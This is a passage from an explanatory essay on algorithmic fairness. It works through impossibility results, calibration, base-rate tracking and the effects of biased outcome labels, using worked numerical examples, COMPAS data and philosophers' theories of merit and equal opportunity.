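Someone who thinks merit is the chance need not see these theorems as a dilemma. Because the imaginary court's scores are the true chances, they are calibrated and violate separation. On this view, COMPAS's unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, though they could still result from a bad tool. Among people who didn't reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the current charge reduced this to 1.72. The rest of the gap might reflect other real differences in risk or flaws in the score, and we can't tell which from the regression.

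### Coins and rooms

All of this can happen even when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes people who are each randomly given a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No predictor could do better, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

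Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4. If the flips match the chances, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads. The predictor predicts heads for everyone whose chance is above 0.5, which is 12 people in A and 10 in B, so it violates independence even though the base rates are equal. Its false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, and its false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. Of the people with a heads prediction, 75% get heads in A and 60% in B.

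Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates all of them at once except calibration within groups. If the predictor is perfectly fair, as Hedden thinks, none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness. Hedden also argues for calibration within groups on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group.

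Defenders of separation could deny that the predictor is perfectly fair, because people in room B whose coins land tails are more likely to get a wrong prediction than their counterparts in room A. This is hard to believe, since nobody deserves anything for a coin flip, but for the same reason coins are a poor model of merit. Hedden's second version avoids this problem by using real people and any real behaviour. An algorithm assigns each person their exact probability of the behaviour, and the people are placed in rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but again nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

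One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that unequal error rates always make a predictor unfair. But they might still make it unfair when the groups have a history of injustice. Hedden grants that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, influence how people behave and which features a predictor has to work with.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. They think using such a model reinforces unjust structures, especially if past injustice caused the lower accuracy. The coins don't count against this view, because nobody could predict more accurately than by reading the labels. But the view doesn't support separation either, since it treats only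 avoidable inaccuracy as unfair, not every gap in error rates.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, on the idea that a fair tool gives the two kinds of mistake the same relative weight in every group. For COMPAS the ratio is 1.6 among Black defendants and 0.5 among white ones. For the coins it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. This doesn't refute Hellman, who treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. Even as evidence, they need careful interpretation. The imaginary court applies one threshold to everybody, and so gives the two mistakes the same relative weight in both groups, yet its ratio is 1 in group C and about 0.12 in group D.

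### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden keeps calibration because it gives a score the same evidential value in every group. Hu (2024) disputes this reason in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Real people belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated within some of them and not others.

Hu's example is Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of Black people, 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the figure is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race doesn't settle which of these numbers is Emily's chance. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Adding more groups doesn't remove it, because only a perfect predictor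 is calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong.

The objection doesn't apply to the coins, because the label gives the exact chance and no further fact about the person could change it. In other cases, the objection is a problem for more than calibration, because anyone who identifies merit with a person's chance also has to say which chance they mean. The answer may vary with the facts the decision-maker has collected. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual.

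Scores can also be calibrated with very little information. If the imaginary court gave everyone in C a score of 0.5 and everyone in D a score of 0.32, both groups' scores would be calibrated. Yet the court would judge people by group alone and treat those with chances of 0.2 and 0.8 alike. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different criterion, *base-rate tracking*. It requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. If one group's base rate is 18 percentage points higher, as C's is, its average score must be 18 points higher too. Eva argues that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

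Calibration implies base-rate tracking, because it makes the average score equal the base rate in each group. Base-rate tracking doesn't imply calibration. If the court added 0.1 to everyone's true chance, its scores would still track base rates but would no longer be calibrated. The coin predictor satisfies Eva's criterion, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms, so Hedden's example can't rule out that criterion.

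The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Eva's intuition. Airports screen everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and many people regard this as a model of fairness. The example shows that a fair decision may ignore differences in risk, but it is less clear that a fair estimate of risk may ignore them.

Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration, so one might hope to combine it with equal errors. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove otherwise. With x and y as before, the gap between a group's average score and its base rate is

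(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y).

If x, y and the gap are the same in two groups, then either p is the same too or x + 1 − y = 0, which again means perfect prediction. Replacing the difference with a ratio doesn't help. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that can hold together with equal average scores in non-trivial cases.

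### When equal opportunity makes the data useless

Equal opportunity alone can also conflict with accuracy when outcomes are uncertain. If the inputs determine the outcome, a perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity. But Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that if the inputs determine only the probability of each outcome, the most accurate predictor that satisfies equal opportunity may be one that gives everybody the same answer.

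One of their examples, scaled to 800 loan applicants, goes as follows:

| | Applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, weaker record | 300 | 45% |
| Group 0, stronger record | 100 | 75% |
| Group 1, weaker record | 200 | 75% |
| Group 1, stronger record | 200 | 80% |

A lender who accepts everyone is right about 520 people, or 65%. Rejecting the 300 applicants with a 45% chance of repaying raises that to 550, or 68.75%. But then only 75 of the 210 people in group 0 who would repay get a loan, compared with all 310 in group 1. To restore equal opportunity, the lender would have to reject about 199 people in group 1 who would repay. Even if it chose whom to reject so as to lose as few correct decisions as possible, it would lose about 137 in group 1 and gain only 30 in group 0. Rejecting fewer people in group 0 shrinks the gain and the loss roughly in proportion, so accepting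 everyone remains the best option under equal opportunity.

The result depends on nobody in group 1 being more likely to default than to repay, which is unusual. Pinzón and colleagues also prove that if each group contains some people with chances of repaying above one half and some with chances below it, a predictor can satisfy equal opportunity and be more accurate than the constant answer. Groups C and D meet that condition. Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether the conflict arises only where the underlying situation is already unfair.

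### What each reading permits

If merit is the chance of an outcome, the court should apply the same threshold to everyone's true risk, whatever their group. How high it sets the threshold may depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Unequal error rates are then acceptable, although they may be a reason to check whether the scores are equally good for both groups.

If merit is the later event, the court should equalize its error rates across groups. With groups C and D, it can do that only by treating people with the same chance differently. For example, it could flag 338 of the 500 people in C with a chance of 0.8, chosen at random, and in D flag all 200 people with that chance plus 65 of the 800 with a chance of 0.2. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 54% and a false positive rate of about 14%. But the other 162 people in C with a chance of 0.8 would go unflagged,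 although their risk is four times that of the 65 lower-risk people flagged in D.

Those 65 have a strong complaint, because the court knew their risk was low. Members of C who would not have reoffended can complain about the single threshold, since they did nothing to deserve a higher rate of false alarms. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting equal average scores. But nobody could have identified these people when the court decided, which favours the single threshold if the chances really are known. A real court has only estimates, and if these are less accurate for one group, some members of that group who look risky would not look risky to a court with better information.

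## Should merit count when injustice has shaped it?

Even a perfectly accurate judgement of merit can reward people for advantages they didn't earn. Suppose the employer with 1,000 places knows exactly which applicants can do the job, and that these are 600 of the 1,000 in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose also that B's applicants went to worse schools, and that if their schools had been as good as A's, another 200 of them would have qualified alongside the 400. These 200 can't do the job today, so better records wouldn't help them, but they can object that they never had the chance to learn.

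### What each theory would have the employer predict

Under the traditional principle of *careers open to talents*, jobs go to the people best able to do them now, however they acquired that ability. *Relative notions of fairness* calls this the narrow view of equality of opportunity. One reason for it is that people who have acquired a skill are entitled to have it count. Another is that society gains when capable people do the work, and rewarding ability encourages everyone to develop it. On this view, the model should predict present qualification. The employer then hires 600 people from A and 400 from B, is not to blame for the gap, and has no duty to close it.

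The philosopher John Rawls thought this principle too weak, because family and school help determine who acquires the skills. His *fair equality of opportunity* requires that people with the same native ability and ambition have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Group B's applicants did not have the same prospects, so their society fails the test. But the principle governs schools and other basic institutions and does not require employers to hire differently. The model would still predict present qualification and select 600 applicants from Group A and 400 from Group B. Once the schools were equal, 1,200 people would qualify for the 1,000 places, and choosing among them at random would select about 500 from each group.

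*Relative notions of fairness* also describes a middle view, which applies Rawls's concern at the moment of decision. On this view, decision-makers should discount differences that past injustice produced, because penalizing people for the effects of an injustice harms its victims again. The target variable is then whether the applicant would have been qualified with equal schooling, which is true of 1,200 applicants. If the employer picks 1,000 of them at random, about 500 come from each group, but about 167 of those from B can't do the job.

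John Roemer, an economist, holds that people should be held responsible for their effort but not for their circumstances. Effort is hard to compare across circumstances, so Roemer ranks people among others from similar circumstances. The model would predict an applicant's rank within that group, and the employer would hire the top half of A and the top half of B. This is the split that independence requires, so 100 of the hires from B can't do the job, though they come closest among the members of B who can't. A Texas law with a similar effect guarantees a place at a state-funded university to everyone in the top 10% of their high school class. Rank within a school still reflects talent and luck as well as effort. If the relevant circumstance is schooling, the employer should rank applicants within schools rather than within A and B, since some members of B may have gone to good schools.

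Amartya Sen argued that actions and qualities have merit because of the good they bring about, so merit depends on what a society values. In a society that dislikes inequality, a hire that reduces it has some merit for that reason alone. The model would then predict each applicant's total contribution to whatever the society values. If hires from B earn a small bonus for reducing inequality, the employer in the example still hires the 1,000 qualified applicants, because being able to do the job is worth more than the bonus. With only 800 places, however, the bonus would put B's 400 qualified applicants first, and the employer would take 400 people from each group. A lottery among the qualified would take about 320 from B and 480 from the other group.

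Claims may also rest on need, so that two applicants have equal claims if they would benefit equally from the job, even if one would do it better. The model would then predict how much the job would improve each applicant's life. If the people who lack the qualification are the worst off, the employer would hire the 1,000 people who can't do the work. That would be absurd, but the same rule would be a sensible way to allocate 1,000 places on a training course.

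| Position | Target variable | Hired from A / B | Hires who can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers open to talents | Qualified now | 600 / 400 | 1,000 |
| Rawls, before school reform | Qualified now | 600 / 400 | 1,000 |
| Rawls, after school reform | Qualified now | About 500 / 500 | 1,000 |
| Middle view | Qualified if schooling had been equal | About 500 / 500 | About 833 |
| Roemer | Rank among people in like circumstances | 500 / 500 | 900 |
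| Sen, with a small bonus for equality | Contribution to what society values | 600 / 400 | 1,000 |
| Need, if the unqualified need the job most | Benefit from having the job | 400 / 600 | 0 |

Separation can't settle this dispute, because it applies to whichever outcome someone picks as the target. If the target is present qualification, hiring the 600 qualified applicants from A and the 400 from B satisfies separation. If the target is qualification under equal schooling, the true positive rate is 100% in A but 67% in B, because the employer hires only 400 of the 600 applicants from B who would have been qualified.

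### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace disagreements like this one to hidden assumptions. They distinguish three spaces. The *construct space* contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The *observed space* contains proxies for those qualities in the data, such as years of experience. The *decision space* contains the predictions or decisions. In each space, the distance between two people is small if they are alike for the purpose at hand.

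Friedler and colleagues call a procedure *fair* if people who are close together in the construct space end up close together in the decision space. Taken strictly, no useful yes-or-no decision can meet this standard, because two nearly identical applicants may fall on opposite sides of the line. Even a looser version is impossible to check directly, because nobody can see the construct space. A decision-maker therefore has to assume something about it, and there are two common assumptions, or worldviews:

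- *What you see is what you get*: moving from the construct space to the observed space hardly changes the distance between any two people.
- *We're all equal*: in the construct space, every group has nearly the same distribution.

Under "what you see is what you get", a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar data similarly. Under "we're all equal", equalizing the groups' results guarantees what Friedler and colleagues call *non-discrimination*, meaning that the process as a whole doesn't distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. Either method causes problems under the wrong worldview. For example, equalizing results when the groups really differ puts some less skilled people ahead of more skilled ones.

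Friedler and colleagues also allow "We're all equal" to mean that the groups are not equal, but decision-makers should treat them as if they were, because the differences come from things nobody in the group controlled, such as the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the two readings need different justifications. Evidence can refute the claim that two groups are equally qualified, as it does in the thousand-places example. Whether to hold the difference against B is a moral question that evidence about present skill can't settle.

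The choice of construct matters too. One college may want students who have achieved a great deal by the time they apply, while another may want those who had the most potential at birth. In the example, if the construct is present qualification, what the employer sees is accurate and the groups are unequal. If the construct is the qualification applicants would have had with equal schooling, 60% of each group is qualified and what the employer sees is wrong about 200 people. The applicants are the same in both cases, so calling the two worldviews rival beliefs about the facts can hide a disagreement about which fact should count.

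### When does a prediction widen a gap?

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use the same framework to ask which fairness criterion suits which worldview. They start from the idea that a gap in decisions needs an equally large gap in the construct to justify it. With Y* as the construct, a yes-or-no model shows *disparity amplification* if

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Y* = 1 | A = a) − P(Y* = 1 | A = b)|.

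In the example, the right-hand side is 20 percentage points if the construct is present qualification. Hiring 600 and 400 doesn't amplify the gap, but hiring 650 and 350 does. Yeom and Tschantz say that a worldview supports a criterion if every model that meets the criterion avoids amplification and every perfect model meets the criterion.

Independence always avoids amplification, because it leaves no gap in decisions. If all groups are equal in the construct, a perfect model also satisfies independence, so the assumption that "we're all equal" supports it. If the groups are not equal, a model that satisfies independence cannot be perfectly accurate. Yeom and Tschantz prove that its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is at most 1 − d/2, where d is the gap in the construct. For a gap of 20 points, the limit is 90%. Roemer's selection reaches this limit, with 100 wrong rejections among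 A's 1,000 applicants and 100 wrong hires among B's.

The "what you see is what you get" assumption, that the recorded outcome is the construct, supports separation. If the assumption holds, a model that satisfies separation never widens the gap between the groups, and a perfect model satisfies separation. But if the recorded outcome differs from the construct, a model can satisfy separation on the records and still amplify the real disparity.

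Neither worldview supports calibration, because applying a threshold to calibrated scores can widen a gap without limit. For example, the imaginary court that knew everyone's chance of reoffending had calibrated scores, and the base rates in groups C and D differed by 18 points, but it flagged 50% of C and 20% of D, a gap of 30 points. Someone who thinks merit is the chance of an outcome can reply that the construct should be whether a person is high-risk, and the gap in that construct is also 30 points.

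The results therefore depend on the construct, just as the worldviews do. If the construct is qualification under equal schooling, the justified gap is zero, and an employer who hires 600 from one group and 400 from the other amplifies it by 20 points. Yeom and Tschantz accept that a construct chosen with history in mind can serve a reparative goal, and that amplifying a gap in favour of an oppressed group may sometimes be fair. They offer no algorithm for removing amplification because they think this would treat the symptom and not the cause.

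### Is independence the right response to injustice?

Equality between groups could mean equal innate potential or equal ability now. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate the two by adding a *potential space*, which represents people's potential at birth. Upbringing, schooling and luck turn this potential into ability. They use *life's bias* for whatever makes equal potential develop into unequal ability. *Measurement bias* arises later, when someone measures those abilities.

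*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* gives an example in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which is measurement bias. Or women may be single parents more often and so find it harder to repay, which is life's bias. The women are not responsible for the difference in either case. If that lack of responsibility is why a lender should correct for measurement bias, it seems an equally good reason to correct for life's bias.

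Not every life's bias is unjust, though. Some differences in ability come from people's own choices. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises children's test scores there. Extra medical screening for a population with a high rate of a genetic disease also seems plainly just, though it affects groups differently. So Hertweck and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should enforce independence if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or an unjust life's bias makes them look different. The thousand-places example meets this condition, so the rule requires 500 hires from each group.

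Hertweck and colleagues think this is the most plausible way to connect independence with injustice, but they reject it and offer a counterexample in each direction.

One example concerns a severe congenital disorder that shortens life and causes great pain. Two groups, green and orange, have the same innate risk. But employers discriminate against green mothers, so they can afford to live only near polluting factories, where the pollution raises their children's risk. A costly therapy before birth prevents the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. A test identifies without error which fetuses will develop the disorder.

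Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 green fetuses and 10 of every 1,000 orange ones would develop the disorder. Doctors who follow the test treat twice as many green patients as orange ones, which violates independence. To satisfy it, they would have to leave ten green children with the disorder, give migraines to ten healthy orange children, or do some of each. Any departure from the test harms somebody without helping anyone else. Nobody therefore has any reason to want independence here, even though the groups have equal potential and the injustice is severe.

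This refutes the general rule, but it relies on there being enough treatment for everyone who needs it, and on people who don't need it being better off without it. Jobs, by contrast, are scarce, and the 200 people in B whom bad schooling held back would all like one, so they have a reason to want a different rule. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many familiar decisions resemble the therapy more than they seem to. A place at a university that is too demanding can harm a student, and release can harm a prisoner who then reoffends. The therapy also goes to people according to need, and injustice increases need. The victims of injustice therefore get more help when decisions follow accurate predictions of need, and less when they follow accurate predictions of ability.

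The other counterexample involves a flood in which rescue drones find more people in a crowded city, where most residents are orange, than in the suburbs, where most are green. A system that maximizes the number of rescues gives an orange resident perhaps ten times a green resident's chance of being rescued. The groups live apart only because of a mild and innocent preference for neighbours of their own group, so injustice did not cause the difference. Yet everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that there is some reason to require independence here, even though the rule's conditions are not met.

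Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less decisive, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are 100 drones, each of which can save four people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending them all to the city saves 400 people, all of them orange. To save equal numbers from each group, the rescuers must send 20 drones to the city and 80 to the suburbs, which saves 80 people from each group and lets 240 more people drown. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between the two allocations. The example still makes it plausible that independence can matter without any past injustice. Whether it matters depends partly on what caused the difference between the groups and partly on how the decision affects the people in each group.

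### Do fairness criteria legitimize inequality?

Kasy and Abebe (2020) argue more broadly, in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, that using most fairness criteria legitimizes inequality instead of challenging it. These criteria compare people of equal merit, and in practice merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's goal, such as profit. Predictive parity, for example, requires the same share of hires to succeed in every group. If an employer can predict merit perfectly and hires everyone who is worth the wage, the decisions are fair by definition under such criteria, whatever caused the differences in merit.

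They construct cases in which measured fairness improves while inequality grows. One of these cases can be illustrated with the figures from the thousand-places example, but with no limit on places. Suppose an applicant is worth hiring if the chance that they are qualified exceeds 30%. An employer who knows only each applicant's group hires all 2,000, because the base rates are 60% and 40%. Predictive parity fails, since 60% of the hires from A are qualified and only 40% of those from B are. If the employer then uses a perfect test, it hires only the 1,000 qualified people. Predictive parity now holds, but half the applicants no longer get jobs.

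In another case, the government stops paying an employer to hire a disadvantaged group. Half of each group is qualified. People in the advantaged group start with a welfare of 1, people in the disadvantaged group start with 0, and a job adds 1. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone except the unqualified members of the advantaged group, and everyone has a welfare of at least 1. Without it, the employer hires only qualified people. This restores predictive parity, but it leaves a quarter of the population at 0 and raises the variance of welfare from 0.19 to 0.5.

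Kasy and Abebe also estimated how long COMPAS defendants would spend in jail under three sets of scores. The first lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point. The second keeps the actual scores. The third gives the maximum score to everyone later recorded as reoffending and the minimum to everyone else.

| Scores | Flagged people who reoffended (Black / white) | Mean days in jail (Black / white) | Difference in days |
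|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves at each step. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between and within the races also grows at each step, but their figures only partly support this. The gap between the races nearly doubles at the first step and stays about the same at the second. At the second step, the range that covers the middle half of all defendants' jail times widens from 25 days to 60. The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else linked the score to time in jail. This is a strong assumption because judges see more than the records contain.

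These cases show that inequality can grow even when a fairness test is passed. This is a serious objection to treating a passed test as sufficient. But using the criterion doesn't commit anyone to accepting the underlying inequality, since a person can want employers to hire by ability and still condemn unequal schools.

Part of the charge is about profit rather than merit. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) imagines a company that promotes the employees who will add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that there was no discrimination because the algorithm maximized profits. We can reject the economist's conclusion and still use merit as the standard if we define merit as skill at the job, but this doesn't help the 200 applicants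 in B, who lack that skill.

Kasy would judge a decision rule by its effects on the welfare of the people it applies to, with more weight on those who are worse off. The quantity to predict is then how much each person would gain from the decision. Equal hiring rates may not be enough by this standard, because if B's members are worse off to begin with, closing the gap means hiring a larger share of B. But a rule based only on applicants' welfare would, like allocation by need, ignore whether the work gets done. Kasy allows a mixed standard that also gives some weight to the decision-maker's profits.

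### Costs to the people selected

Setting merit aside can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Taken to its conclusion, the middle view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who can't repay it, because they could have repaid it if their ancestors had not been oppressed. *Relative notions of fairness* calls such a result extreme. The borrower would still owe the money and would default.

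The objection is weaker when the skill can be taught. A university can run summer classes for students from poor schools, who may get lower grades for years but still do as well as others once they start work. The objection has no force in health insurance, because a customer with an expensive condition needs no skill to benefit from a policy at the ordinary price.

It therefore matters to the employer whether the 200 could learn the job in a reasonable time, which is a different question from whether they would have been qualified if they had gone to better schools. One person who would have done well at a good school may now need years to catch up, while another may need only a six-month course.

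### Should the remedy be in the prediction?

An employer who wants to compensate for bad schooling could train the model to predict who would have qualified with equal schools. Nobody can observe this, and estimating it takes strong assumptions. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't distinguish B's 400 qualified applicants from the 200 who still need training. If the employer draws lots among the 1,200 people the model identifies, about 167 of those hired won't be able to do the job, and the employer won't know which ones.

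It is better to predict present qualification and make the adjustment in the decision. By lowering the threshold for B, the employer can hire B's 400 qualified applicants and the 100 who come closest to qualifying. Each group gets 500 places, as under the lottery, but there are 67 fewer unqualified hires and the employer knows which hires need training. The employer can also choose a smaller correction, such as 550 places for A and 450 for B, with 50 unqualified hires. People can then see the size of the correction and debate it.

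The law may limit adjustments of this kind. Yeom and Tschantz mention *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out the results of a valid, job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

Rawls's remedy comes much earlier, in school. Better schools would raise the number of qualified applicants from 1,000 to 1,200, and no employer would have to hire anyone without the skill. This is the best outcome for the next generation, but it comes too late for people who have already left school. If they have a claim now, they need a second remedy.

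### Who should bear the cost?

Under the broad view associated with Rawls, taxpayers pay for the schools, while under the middle view the decision-maker pays, at least at first. An employer who trains 100 people may lose them to a rival before the training pays for itself, so one who cares only about profit may not train them, even if society as a whole would gain. A public subsidy would solve that problem and spread the cost more widely.

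A subsidy doesn't compensate the 100 qualified applicants from A who lose their places when the groups get 500 each. They benefited from better schools but did not design them, and they may believe they earned their lead in a fair contest. *Relative notions of fairness* reports Roemer's view that such disputes are ultimately about "when the competition starts", meaning the age from which people are responsible for how they compare with others. It is easier to discount the advantages of a school-leaver applying to college than those of someone who has spent 20 years in a profession.

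Extra places avoid this conflict. If the employer could fund 1,200 posts, it could hire everyone who is qualified and the 200 whom bad schooling held back, 600 from each group. In *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, Lee (2025) proposes something similar for universities. Everyone whose raw score reaches the cutoff gets in as usual. Applicants from poorer backgrounds then receive a small correction to their scores, and those whose corrected scores reach the same cutoff get additional places. In a simulation with the test results of 6,377 Korean students, this added between four and nine people.

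The scheme displaces nobody, but it compensates for very little. The largest correction Lee tries is 7.5 points, for the poorest student, although a difference of one standard deviation in social background is associated with a gap of several dozen points. A correction that matched the disadvantage would require many more places, which somebody would have to fund.

It is even harder to say how much a single firm should do to remedy injustice. In 2016, journalists looked at where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that a Black resident's chance of living in one of those areas was less than half a white resident's. Amazon said it chose the areas based on cost and efficiency. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks that this perpetuated old injustices, but asks how much responsibility Amazon has for remedying centuries of them, and who gets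 to decide. People can find a fairness definition to support almost any answer, so Narayanan argues that the question should be settled through democratic politics and that scholars should try to change public opinion.

This argument is persuasive about legitimacy, since neither a firm's engineers nor a philosopher has the authority to set the level of compensation for a whole society. But redistribution is unpopular in the United States, as Narayanan points out, and people who have waited generations for better schools may have to wait as long for the public to agree that employers should compensate for the lack of them.

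## What do fairness tests show when the recorded outcomes are biased?

Until now, the employer with 1,000 places has known exactly who can do the job. Suppose instead that managers watch all 2,000 applicants do a day's work and record each one as qualified or unqualified. In group A, 600 of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the managers record everyone correctly. In group B, 400 of the 1,000 are qualified, but the managers record one in four of them as unqualified, so the records show only 300.

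If a model predicts these records perfectly, it selects 600 people from A and 300 from B. The employer then has 100 empty places and turns away 100 people who could have filled them.

An auditor who checks this model against the records finds a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so the model passes a test of separation. Measured against the actual outcomes, its true positive rate is 100% in group A and 75% in group B.

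The scores also pass a calibration test, because the records show everyone with a score of 1 as qualified and everyone with a score of 0 as unqualified. In fact, 100 of the 700 people in B with a score of 0 (14%) can do the job, compared with none of the 400 in A. Following up the 900 people hired wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of them can do the work.

Only a test of independence finds a disparity, since the acceptance rates are 60% and 30%. This test doesn't use the records, so errors in them can't distort it. But 20 points of the 30-point gap come from a real difference in qualification and 10 from the managers' mistakes, and the acceptance rates alone aren't enough to separate the two.

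Now suppose someone builds a second model that is right about every applicant:

| A / B | Model that copies the records | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 600 / 300 | 600 / 400 |
| True positive rate, by the records | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, by the records | 0% / 0% | 0% / 14% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified, by the records | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |
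| Real true positive rate | 100% / 75% | 100% / 100% |

When tested against the records, the better model fails both separation and calibration, and seems too generous to B. An employer who wanted to pass the tests would go back to the worse one. Accuracy on the records also favours the worse model, which scores 100% while the better one scores 95%. In reality, the worse model is 95% accurate and the better one 100%. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that a court may accept a model's accuracy as a justification for unequal results, but that accuracy on biased records is a poor measure of how well the model really works.

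*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the *biased ruler effect* and demonstrates it with models that mark out regions of a picture. The experimenters corrupted some of their clean labels and measured how well the model's regions overlapped with the corrupted and the clean sets. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, when corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 measured against the clean ones.

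### How the records go wrong

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) describes label bias in yes-or-no records with four probabilities, two for each group: the chance that a truly positive case is recorded as negative, and the chance that a truly negative case is recorded as positive. In the paper's example, one of the four is 25% and the others are zero. These probabilities don't specify which people are mislabeled, which depends on what causes the errors.

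Human judgement is one source of bias in recorded outcomes. Around 2017, Amazon was developing a CV-screening tool that marked applicants down for phrases such as the name of a women's chess team. Amazon says it never used the tool. The tool was trained on past hiring for technical jobs, in which the company had mostly chosen men. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* offers two possible explanations. Recruiters may have undervalued women, so the data understated their ability, or society may have discouraged women from technical work, so fewer were suitable candidates. The tool wasn't necessarily less accurate for women when measured against the old decisions. Comparing error rates on such data shows only whether a model's predictions match the recruiters' decisions equally often for men and women.

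A model can also make the recruiters' bias worse, as *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out. Suppose 60% of the applicants from B with a certain education and test result can do the job, but recruiters overlook a quarter of the capable ones, so only 45% are recorded as capable. A model trained on these records will give each of these applicants a 45% chance of success. An employer who hires only those with a chance above 50% will reject them all, although the recruiters would have approved 45% of them.

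Unequal detection is another source of error. Arrest records miss a smaller share of reoffenders in groups that the police watch more closely. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, cite UK reports from 2020 that police were nine times as likely to stop and search Black people as white people.

A test then counts uncaught reoffenders as people who didn't reoffend. If the tool rated them high-risk, they look like false alarms. The COMPAS figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the police never rearrested some of the reoffenders in Broward County, that COMPAS gave these people high scores as often as it did the reoffenders who were caught, and that the police arrested nobody who was innocent. The table recalculates ProPublica's counts for several invented shares of uncaught reoffenders:

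| Reoffenders not caught (Black / white) | False positive rate | Share of flagged people who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0%, as in the records | 45% / 23% | 63% / 59% |
| 20% / 20% | 35% / 18% | 79% / 74% |
| 10% / 30% | 41% / 12% | 70% / 84% |
| 30% / 10% | 22% / 21% | 90% / 66% |

The company's defence was that a high score meant about the same for both groups. That defence fails if the police watched Black defendants more closely, as in the third row. A flagged white defendant would then be much more likely to have reoffended than a flagged Black one, and the gap in false positive rates would be larger than ProPublica reported. That gap nearly disappears in the last row, but only because the police there miss three times as large a share of Black reoffenders as of white ones.

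The third source is past selection, since a firm sees job performance only for the people it hired. Suppose a manager once hired all 600 qualified people in A and 300 of the 400 in B. The database contains only these 900, so the 100 whom the manager overlooked are missing. In these data the true positive rate is 600 out of 600 for A and 300 out of 300 for B, so a test that compares the two rates again shows no disparity. If the manager took people from B only when they were outstanding, the hires from B may even perform better than those from A, and the data could make the group that suffered the discrimination look better than it is.

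Errors of this kind don't correct themselves, because a firm finds out about its bad hires but not about the good applicants it rejected. Wachter and colleagues conclude that often the only way to check error rates properly would be to accept some applicants at random, which they think banks, for example, are very unlikely to do.

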